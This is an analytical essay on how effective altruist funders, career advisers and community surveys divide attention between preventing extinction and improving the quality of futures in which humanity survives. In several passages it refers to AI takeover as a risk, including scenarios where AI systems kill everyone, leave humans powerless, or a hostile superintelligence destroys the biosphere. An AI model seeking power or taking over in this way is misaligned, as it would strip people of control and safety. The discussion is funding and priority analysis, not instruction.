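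Some of these commitments cover several years, so spending will probably rise more gradually. For example, Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, is to receive $68 million over three.

Coefficient Giving concentrates on AI within its spending on catastrophic risks, but those risks do not dominate its budget as a whole. It directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so the $416 million in that year's column was at most 42% of the total. For 2026, it raised its commitment to the global health programs that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion. The new commitment is more than twice the $418 million in grants that GiveWell committed in 2025, according to GiveWell's *Scaling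 Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, concentrates even more on AI. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), it allocated $34.33 million in 2025, including about $29 million for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity. The remaining 8% or so went to other causes, including fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics. Even if all of that remainder improved the quality of the future, it would be a small part of the fund's giving, though some of the AI money may have served that purpose too.

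Only rough estimates exist of how effective altruism as a whole divides its money among causes. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) estimates that about 30% goes to global catastrophic risks, up from about 20% in 2024, and about 50% to global health. Its author made the estimate with help from the AI system Claude. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell account for about 80% of the money, so these shares largely reflect their decisions.

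Public databases can also mislead. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) at first concluded that funding had fallen steadily since 2022, but withdrew the conclusion when readers supplied missing data. One reader noted that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The same writer's quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants showed that, over roughly five years, funding for AI had grown while funding for other areas had stayed about the same. Another reader found this hard to reconcile with cuts at well-known groups outside AI, such as ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster.

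### How the sorting of AI alignment changes the result

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. The grant is larger than the $157 million Coefficient Giving gave to technical AI safety in all of 2025, which was spread across more than 200 grants. It is also about as large as all the biosecurity commitments reported for 2026 combined.

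A main aim of alignment research is to prevent AI systems from taking over the world. A grant for this research helps to prevent human extinction if a takeover would kill everyone, and a different existential catastrophe if it would leave people alive but powerless. On Bostrom's broader definition of extinction, even a takeover that killed every human would not count as extinction if the AI systems survived.

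The next table divides Coefficient Giving's $416 million for 2025 among the three purposes under four assumptions. For simplicity, it counts all the AI money as meant to prevent takeover and all the biosecurity money as meant to prevent extinction. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Assumption about AI takeover | Preventing extinction | Preventing other existential catastrophes | Improving surviving futures |
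|---|---|---|---|
| It kills everyone, which counts as extinction | 416 | 0 | 0 |
| It kills everyone in a third of cases and leaves people permanently powerless in the rest | 182 | 234 | 0 |
| AI civilization counts as survival but is nearly worthless | 65 | 351 | 0 |
| AI civilization counts as survival and keeps half of the future's value | 65 | 0 | 351 |

Every row covers the same projects, but the share of money counted as preventing extinction falls from 100% to 16%. In the last row, the other 84% counts as improving futures in which humanity survives, although most of the people who do this work would say they are trying to prevent a disaster.

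The simplifying assumptions probably overstate how much of the money is for preventing extinction, because many of the pandemics that biosecurity work could prevent would leave survivors. The grant to Epoch AI is hard to classify because better information about AI could help with any of the three purposes.

One way around the difficulty is to classify AI work without asking whether a takeover would kill everyone. A forum commenter, tylermjohn, suggested dividing the work into ensuring that humans have final control over AI systems and ensuring that humans do good things with that control. Most alignment research would then count as work on control. The commenter called the idea "far from perfect", and pandemic work has no obvious place in it. But it separates research on whether an AI system will obey its operators from research on what they should tell it to do, and the second is closer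 to what critics of maxipok want more of.

### Career advice and community opinion

80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on how to do good with their careers, publishes a ranking of the world's most pressing problems. When Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted the list in January, the top three were:

1. Power-seeking AI systems
2. Extreme power concentration
3. Engineered pandemics

80,000 Hours has ranked advanced AI and catastrophic pandemics at the top of its problem list since 2016. Of the problems it ranks highest, engineered pandemics are the most clearly an extinction risk. Extreme concentration of power would usually leave humanity alive, and power-seeking AI raises the same question as the alignment grants. The ranking therefore fits a focus on existential catastrophes better than one on extinction alone.

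In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 80,000 Hours writes that considering work on AI-enabled seizures of power might be even more important than considering work on AI takeover, because so few people work on the former. It also lists some "emerging priorities", which it describes as more speculative for now. These include the moral status of digital minds, the gradual loss of human influence to AI, and s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Of these, the moral status of digital minds is the clearest example of a problem about the quality of the future if humanity survives.

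80,000 Hours' list of the most pressing problems is meant to show where more people are needed, so a high rank is not evidence that many people already work on a problem. The organization's *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other risks.

Surveys measure what members of the movement think should happen. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) analyzed about 1,850 responses to that year's survey of the effective altruism community. Participants rated each cause on a five-point scale from "not any resources" to "top priority".

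| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | About 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | About 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |

Since 2022, only AI risks and animal welfare have risen in priority. Biosecurity has fallen, and nuclear security and other existential risks have declined since 2020. Grants have shifted in the same way, towards AI and away from other catastrophic risks.

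The survey also asked how the movement should divide its resources. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports average answers of 35.0% for longtermist causes, 36.6% for near-term causes that help humans, 24.3% for near-term causes that help animals and 10.0% for everything else. These add up to almost 106%, so they can only be approximate. People who described themselves as highly engaged would give 38.9% to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged.

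The longtermist option included global catastrophic risks, so someone who wanted to prevent extinction and someone who wanted to improve future values could give it the same share. The published ratings don't separate these two aims either. Some of the support for AI safety would also exist without longtermism. Participants were neutral on average about whether effects on the very long-term future matter most, but their answers formed two separate clusters, which suggests they were divided. A reader pointed out that people who expect dangerous AI within ten years have reason to worry about it even if they ignore later generations. Still, the two views tend to go together. The researchers replied that participants who rated AI higher also allocated almost twice as much to longtermist causes.

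### The debate of March 2025

The most direct attempt to measure opinion on survival and quality took place on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, asked users whether they agreed that preventing "our" extinction is more useful "on the margin" than improving the futures in which we survive. "On the margin" meant judging where the next available person or donation would do the most good. Users could answer on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and explain their position in a comment. The summary post, *Best of*, includes an image of the final vote but no numerical result. The comments show that people interpreted the question differently.

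A footnote defined "our" extinction as that of all intelligent life originating on Earth, and Cotton-Barratt accepted this definition. He thought that most existential catastrophes caused by AI would not kill everyone, and that many of those that did would leave AI systems able to act in the universe. Under this definition, he considered work on AI risk almost entirely a way of improving futures where "we" survive, even if all humans die, so he disagreed with the statement. Another user, Robi Rahman, wondered whether he had read the scale backwards.

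William Kiely read the same footnote but ignored it because it contradicted the ordinary meaning of "extinction". He counted an AI takeover that ended the human species as extinction, and he agreed fairly strongly with the statement. Two people who both gave top priority to preventing an AI takeover could therefore vote on opposite sides.

Tremlett considered expanding the definition of extinction to include a takeover by AI systems without consciousness or moral value. Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagreed about what has moral value would then disagree about what counts as extinction. He also asked how to classify a world in which only a small part of an AI system had any value. The "curtailed potential" clause raises much the same problem.

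Other participants doubted that the choice was real. Peter Wildeford, who thought it very hard to kill every human, wrote that much policy work on global catastrophes covers many threats short of extinction. The forum user jackva argued that few projects differ predictably in whether they help with survival or with quality, so settling the question would have little practical benefit. This is true of much work on AI, but less so of projects that mainly serve one goal, such as stockpiling protective masks for a pandemic or passing a law about the moral status of digital minds.

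Jelle Donders leaned towards disagreeing with the statement, but said he would lean towards agreeing if it compared existential risk with helping humanity to thrive. People like him could vote against extinction work and still accept maxipok. Averaging all the votes would have combined his position with those of people who reject maxipok altogether.

### Who worked on quality

Some groups had been working on the quality of the future long before the debate. The Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering study how to avoid futures with enormous amounts of suffering. Most such futures would be existential catastrophes under Bostrom's definition, so their research is mainly about preventing catastrophes other than extinction. But unlike most work on existential risk, it does not assume that survival is good. One participant in Tremlett's thread, who had joined the movement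 because of the Center for Reducing Suffering, thought that preventing extinction could well do more harm than good. They were also unsure whether anyone could reliably improve the long-term future, and cited recent doubts among researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

The Sentience Institute studies how people come to extend moral concern to animals and artificial minds. If a society permanently treated digital minds slightly better, that could be the kind of smaller trajectory change Beckstead described. Campaigns for farm animals might also improve the long-term future by changing people's values, but funders and surveys usually count them as near-term work, so the longtermist totals may leave out some of this effort.

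Whether work on quality is rare also depends on whose work is counted. In the thread, Derek Shiller, who disagreed with the statement, wrote that few people think about how to reach a worthwhile future. Another user replied that environmentalists, libertarians and nearly all other political movements want to steer humanity in a better direction. Shiller answered that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years, and that far fewer people are planning for a time when human-level AI is common. The grants and surveys cover little of what political movements do, so they show only that work on quality has been a minor activity among longtermists.

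MacAskill brought the subject to a wide audience in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. One part covers trajectory changes, with chapters on moral change and the lock-in of values, and another covers protecting civilization from extinction, collapse and stagnation. The book gave values a much more prominent place than they had in most longtermist grantmaking.

Since 2025, Forethought has studied how good the future would be if humanity survives as a subject in its own right, most directly in *Better Futures*. It also studies how to prepare for a world transformed by AI. In its letter for 2025, Coefficient Giving reported that several of its longest-serving researchers on broad AI strategy had left, and named Forethought as one excellent place for such work. Coefficient Giving said it was glad to support the work in some cases, but that turning a good theoretical paper into a grantmaking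 plan was still a large step.

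## Why the work concentrated on extinction-level risks

Grantmakers could more easily name a catastrophe and look for ways to prevent it than turn a theory of good futures into a list of projects. This was one of the first reasons longtermists gave for concentrating on existential risk. They also gave other reasons, some of them years after they had settled on their priorities. Some of these reasons would justify the concentration if they are right, while others only help explain it.

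### Practical advantages of working on risk

Beckstead gave his own reasons in his 2013 dissertation. He argued that people can do good by reducing existential risk while knowing almost nothing about the distant future, that the threats are real, and that markets, governments and philanthropists have little incentive to deal with them. The dissertation argued for trajectory changes in general, but most of its examples were about reducing existential risk, partly because he thought this kind was easier to understand than other ways of affecting the far future.

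The strongest reason is our ignorance of the far future. To justify deflecting an asteroid, people need only believe that the future is worth having, whatever governments or religions their descendants will have in a million years. But to improve a constitution for space, they have to predict which clauses will last and whether later generations will be better off under them.

That advantage is smaller for some dangers than for others. We may know that preventing an AI catastrophe would be good and still have little idea how to do it. Luke Muehlhauser led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, when he made the case for its work in *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013). By "Friendly AI" he meant smarter-than-human AI with a positive impact. He thought the most dubious and least explored step in his argument was the claim that Friendly AI research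 was the most promising way to make machine intelligence turn out better.

Beckstead's point about neglect applies to quality as well. Bostrom argues that existential risk is neglected because safety is a public good. A country that pays for an asteroid defense protects everyone but gets only a small part of the benefit. Even a world government would count only the benefits to people now alive. Future generations would gladly pay enormous sums for a little more safety, but they can't. They can't pay for better institutions either, and living people have less at stake in how distant galaxies are governed than in whether a pandemic kills them.

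How neglected a problem is also changes over time. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, MacAskill recalled a period when MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute were almost the only places to work on AI takeover or donate to such work. He counted dozens by 2025, and Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments have since passed a rate of a billion dollars a year. Neglect is therefore a weaker reason to give the field more money now than it was to enter it in 2013, when it was a good one.

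The best objection to Beckstead's reasons is that they compare specific risks with vague improvements, when some improvements are specific too. People can anticipate particular decisions, such as a treaty on who may settle other star systems or a constitution that AI systems will enforce. Choosing the right terms would still be hard, but the difficulty would be closer to that of AI safety research, where the problem is also definite and the solutions are uncertain.

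### Leaving the choice to wiser successors

Bostrom's advice to leave large choices to a wiser humanity gives a more principled reason to put survival first. If we don't know which future is best, keeping many futures available until we know more has what economists call option value. Bostrom himself made this argument, as a second way of understanding why existential risk matters.

The argument uses each of the improvements he hoped for. Better coordination and technology would give people more options. Better judgment would let them foresee where each option would lead, and uncorrupted values would make them want the good ones.

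Bostrom compared the present to a rocket in midair. A rocket is stable on the launch pad and in space, but in between it burns fuel that will soon run out. Cutting the engines back until it hovers would only delay a crash, so it is better to burn fuel quickly and escape the Earth's gravity. He thought humanity should likewise look for a path to lasting safety, even if some stages of it are less stable than standing still. The order of the stages matters, since a civilization that invents certain weapons before it learns to coordinate may be doomed.

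In *The Precipice*, Ord turned a similar idea into a plan. Humanity would first reach "existential security", where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. Then, in a period he calls the long reflection, it would work out what kind of future is best before trying to achieve it. Under this plan, people alive today can work on safety and leave most questions about the ideal future to their descendants.

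The plan may appeal even to people who doubt that the future will be good, because survival would keep open the choice to end humanity later. In a note, Bostrom suggested that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end its own existence, for use in the unlikely event that long and careful deliberation showed this to be best. He warned that such a capability would help only a civilization wise enough not to use it by mistake. However, the futures with the most suffering would probably be ones whose rulers had never deliberated carefully, or did not care, so the option would be least likely to help in those futures.

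The more likely later people are to choose well, the more strongly option value favors survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future is worth 100 units if the survivors make their lasting choices wisely and 20 if they don't. The table shows how much expected value one more percentage point would add to the future, whether it raised the chance of survival or the chance of wise choices.

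| Chance that survivors choose wisely | Average value of survival | Gain from one more point of survival | Gain from one more point of wise choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 92 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

In this example, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds more value than raising the chance of a wise choice by one point only if that choice is already more than 55% likely. If a catastrophe is defined as losing at least 90% of the attainable value, the future worth 20 units also counts as OK, so a follower of maxipok would see no reason to make a wise choice more likely.

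Wise successors must also arrive before anyone makes the lasting choices. MacAskill told the symposium that he considered lock-in this century "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replied that his gut reaction was to consider extinction at least as likely, though he had not thought about it much and the answer depended on what counts as lock-in. If the two are even roughly as likely as each other, people who want a long reflection must prevent extinction and also stop anyone from making permanent decisions before the reflection is over.

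Beckstead put a similar condition on the idea in 2013. He granted a critic that people worry more about extinction because later generations can be expected to find and repair most other flaws, if they have the right values and are roughly on the right track. Securing those conditions largely means working on the future's quality, perhaps by keeping any one group from seizing permanent power or by delaying the division of space. Some of that work would also prevent existential catastrophes, but an unwise choice that left half of the future's value would usually not count as one. The option-value argument therefore supports protecting both survival and the ability to correct mistakes. It would justify concentrating on survival alone only if that ability were already fairly safe.

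### Agreement among people who want different futures

People who disagree about the best future can still agree that they want one. Bostrom collected reasons for reducing existential risk that do not depend on adding up welfare:

- A catastrophe would frustrate a great many strong preferences.
- Most people might favor prevention after informed democratic deliberation, even if nobody represents future generations.
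- We may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us.
- Religious believers might expect God to be displeased if people wrecked his creation.

He also argued from simpler cases that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, then killing everyone is presumably wrong too. He acknowledged that these views may differ greatly in how much priority they give the task. The philosopher James Lenman has even argued that it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, as long as it doesn't happen too soon.

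Bostrom used this agreement to support reducing existential risk, but did not compare that goal with improving the quality of the future. Forum writers such as OscarD made the comparison years later, noting that a broader coalition supports preventing extinction. They were describing an advantage of work on survival, not explaining why anyone had chosen it.

tylermjohn took a harsher view in the *Existential Choices Symposium*. He described trajectory changes, in what he called a cynical and oversimplified way, as "longterm power grabs" by people with a particular set of values. If a group succeeds in making the far future reflect its values, people with other values lose. Preventing extinction has few losers of this kind. This gives people a moral reason for restraint as well as a practical one, since it may be wrong for a small movement to decide what everyone's descendants will value.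 He also saw a point in favor of trajectory changes. Powerful people compete mostly for power in the present, so they may not resist a change that moves power only in the distant future.

People who agree on a goal may disagree about how to reach it. Nearly everyone opposes human extinction, but many would oppose a strong world government that prevented it. Bostrom notes that some dangers might require every state to monitor each significant group or individual in its territory. In the symposium, David Moss, who works on surveys of the effective altruism community, agreed that reducing the risk of extinction may sound more appealing than "longtermist trajectory change". But he suggested that a concrete policy such as promoting democracy might appeal to more people than reducing risk from AI. He added that his team's early work did not support that suggestion.

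The agreement also covers only some of the outcomes that count as existential catastrophes under maxipok. People with different values can agree that a pandemic must not kill everyone, but they are less likely to agree that a contented world that never develops advanced technology has suffered an existential catastrophe. And some ways of improving the quality of the future could attract wide support, such as a rule that no single country or company may claim most of the solar system.

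A broad coalition against a danger also reduces the need for longtermists to work on it. Two participants in the symposium doubted MacAskill's trillion-dollar estimate of what a little more safety is worth to Americans, which he had based on the official value of a statistical life. Christopher Clay noted that governments spend far more per life saved on air safety than on preventing disease, which suggests that the official value doesn't measure what the public wants. Tremlett thought that a figure designed for small trade-offs could not be used to estimate what a country would pay to avoid extinction. If MacAskill is right, others will increasingly fund work on survival, and longtermists can do more good elsewhere. But if his critics are right, there is less support for this work than there appears to be, which weakens the claim that such support makes the work easier.

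### Risks that could kill people now alive

People who think the risk of extinction this century is high have a reason to work on survival that doesn't depend on concern for distant generations. Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, gave this reason as his own. He worked full-time on AI safety but was highly skeptical of total utilitarianism, cared more about living people than about distant future ones, and did not really think of himself as a longtermist. He argued that the work was justified if AI had at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, or if engineered or natural pandemics had at least a 0.1% chance. With about eight billion people alive, those chances amount to 80 million and 8 million expected deaths. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%.

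Two months later, the writer Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, advised people to talk to the public about dangers instead of philosophy. He pointed out that most of the pandemic and nuclear projects that longtermists funded were meant to prevent disasters in the next 10 to 30 years. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the death of everyone is worth

7 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 7,000 lives

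He estimated that saving that many through the charities GiveWell recommends would cost about $30 million. He thought the same amount could probably reduce the risk of extinction by much more than one in a million, which would make the work worth funding even if only living people counted. *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, an article in the newsletter Slow Boring, likewise holds that curbing existential risk seems important even without any big philosophical ideas.

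Both posts were mainly about how to persuade newcomers, and they do not show that concern for living people started the concentration on risk. MIRI's early statements suggest otherwise. In his 2013 case for Friendly AI, Muehlhauser relied on Beckstead's thesis that the long-run path of our descendants matters most. He compared humanity to people launching a probe toward solar systems that will soon be out of reach forever. Their actions on Earth can affect those systems only by changing what the probe carries. He thought superintelligence might be like the probe, because its values could override every other influence on the far future. An organizational profile by MIRI (2014) begins its explanation of the group's purpose with the point that future people vastly outnumber those alive today.

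These are one organization's public statements, and later donors and researchers may well have had different motives. As people came to see the risk from AI as higher and nearer, more of them could support the work to protect themselves and their families. Near-term risk therefore explains the work's growth better than its origins.

Someone who counts only living people also has no special reason to concentrate on extinction. One commenter on Alexander's post observed that such a person would consider an increase in deaths from 80% to 81% of the population as bad as an increase from 99% to 100%. This is close to the ranking Parfit rejected. On this view, refuges that would keep a few survivors alive look much less valuable, and ordinary disaster prevention looks more valuable. Nanda agreed that the difference between extinction and the collapse of civilization matters to longtermists but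 said he did not care about it as much.

Other commenters named further differences. If the risk from AI over the next 30 years were only 0.1%, a longtermist might still rank it first, while someone who discounted future benefits at 5% a year might not. Longtermists also need the risk to stay low permanently, whereas people concerned with their own lifetimes need that only until they die. One commenter found it suspicious that adding all future generations to the people we care about would leave our priorities unchanged.

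In a comment on Alexander's post, MacAskill raised the most important objection for the choice between survival and quality. He recommended promoting goals rather than the current means of reaching them. People who give up meat for their health, for example, may replace beef with chicken, which could be worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to provide the same amount of meat. Similarly, people who join to prevent an AI catastrophe may have no interest in other ways to improve the long-term future. He was particularly worried that researchers might solve the alignment problem and that someone would then use AI to lock in highly suboptimal values. He thought a large percentage of the future's expected value is lost this way. Nanda accepted a related risk, that a movement built on his argument might fail to notice the next important problem.

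MacAskill also doubted that talking about existential risk was more persuasive than talking about longtermism. He reported tests by the research group Rethink Priorities in which educated members of the public reacted about equally well to both kinds of message. When asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten dangers, they ranked AI last. Another commenter replied that two of the three most successful messages had emphasized risk.

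Work to reduce near-term extinction risks also helps people alive today, which most work on the quality of the future does not. Preventing an engineered pandemic helps people now and may also help people in a million years, while better rules for distant galaxies would help only people in the far future. This is a good reason to favor survival if one is unsure whether future generations count as much as the living. It makes almost no difference to a convinced total utilitarian, because the eight billion people alive today are less than a millionth of the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's lowest estimate.

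### A definition that seemed to include quality

Bostrom's definition of existential risk mentions the loss of humanity's potential, so people who worked on existential risk could believe they had already taken the quality of the future into account. This is a retrospective inference from how people used the term, but a January 2014 discussion of what the term covered makes it plausible (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014, *Conversation on existential risk*). Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell and was choosing causes for the project that became Coefficient Giving.

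Yudkowsky pointed out that sudden extinction was only one of the four categories in Bostrom's original paper, and that whimpers were existential risks too. Karnofsky replied that common usage didn't include them. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that people in the field used the term for anything that stops humanity from colonizing the galaxy. Taken literally, even this broad definition leaves out most of the question of quality, since a civilization could settle every star and use them badly. The remark shows how easily reaching the stars could be treated as equivalent to a good future, though Yudkowsky surely wanted more than settlement. The mission statement that he and Muehlhauser had agreed on for MIRI a year earlier included a superintelligence with "humane, stable goals".

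Karnofsky preferred to study global catastrophic risks, a class that includes disasters from which humanity might recover, rather than draw a sharp line around existential risk. He argued that living standards began to improve rapidly only with the Industrial Revolution, and that nobody fully understands what keeps them improving, so any disaster of unprecedented size might end that progress permanently. He also thought that most of the danger from bioterrorism and climate change lay in catastrophes short of extinction. Muehlhauser objected that GiveWell was spending its time on catastrophes that mattered little for the far future. Yudkowsky added that a disaster with a 90% chance of permanently ending humanity's expansion is 90 times as bad as one with a 1% chance.

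Estimates of extinction risk also depend on what counts as extinction. In the *Existential Choices Symposium*, the forum user finm put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at much less than 1%, since AI systems that replaced humans would count as survivors. MacAskill thought there might be a 1–5% chance of passing a point of no return, after which humans and most other mammals are gone and no species capable of technology ever evolves again. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the risk from AI at about 90% without a global moratorium. He expected a hostile superintelligence to destroy the biosphere and did not think the superintelligence would count as life that matters morally. Someone who combined Colbourn's figure with finm's definition would greatly overestimate how much of the danger is extinction.

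A broad definition of existential risk cannot justify giving little attention to the quality of the future. It includes only drastic losses, and including a loss in the definition does not by itself lead anyone to work on it. Bostrom himself complained about the focus on extinction.

### How much concentration the reasons support

Even a strong reason to prefer survival does not support working on nothing else. Suppose each doubling of the resources for a problem does the same amount of good, as in Forethought's model of a typical problem. Let a doubling do a units of good for survival and b units for quality. The best share for quality is then

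b ÷ (a + b)

If doubling the resources spent on survival does four times as much good as doubling those spent on the quality of the future, quality should still get a fifth of the total. A 2% share for quality would be right only if doubling the resources for survival did 49 times as much good.

Beckstead's point about ignorance could justify a ratio that high for diffuse efforts to improve culture, whose long-run effects are almost impossible to predict, but is much less likely to justify one for specific decisions about AI constitutions or the ownership of space. Wise successors could also justify it if they were very likely to arrive in time and fix nearly every flaw, which is hard to assume when lock-in is possible this century. Wider agreement makes some projects easier but also attracts other funders. Near-term danger can justify a very high ratio, without any appeal to maxipok, for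 people who give little weight to distant generations.

The formula also assumes that both fields are large enough for each doubling to help. In 2013 longtermists had little money and few researchers, and they may have done better to build one field than to start two. That would justify beginning with existential risk, which had identifiable threats and people ready to study them, but not keeping the same concentration once a single funder commits a billion dollars a year. At that level, 2% would pay for $20 million of work on the future's quality. MacAskill argued in the symposium that this work includes many separate areas and that it would be surprising if all of them proved intractable, so longtermists could use some of the money to find out which are tractable.
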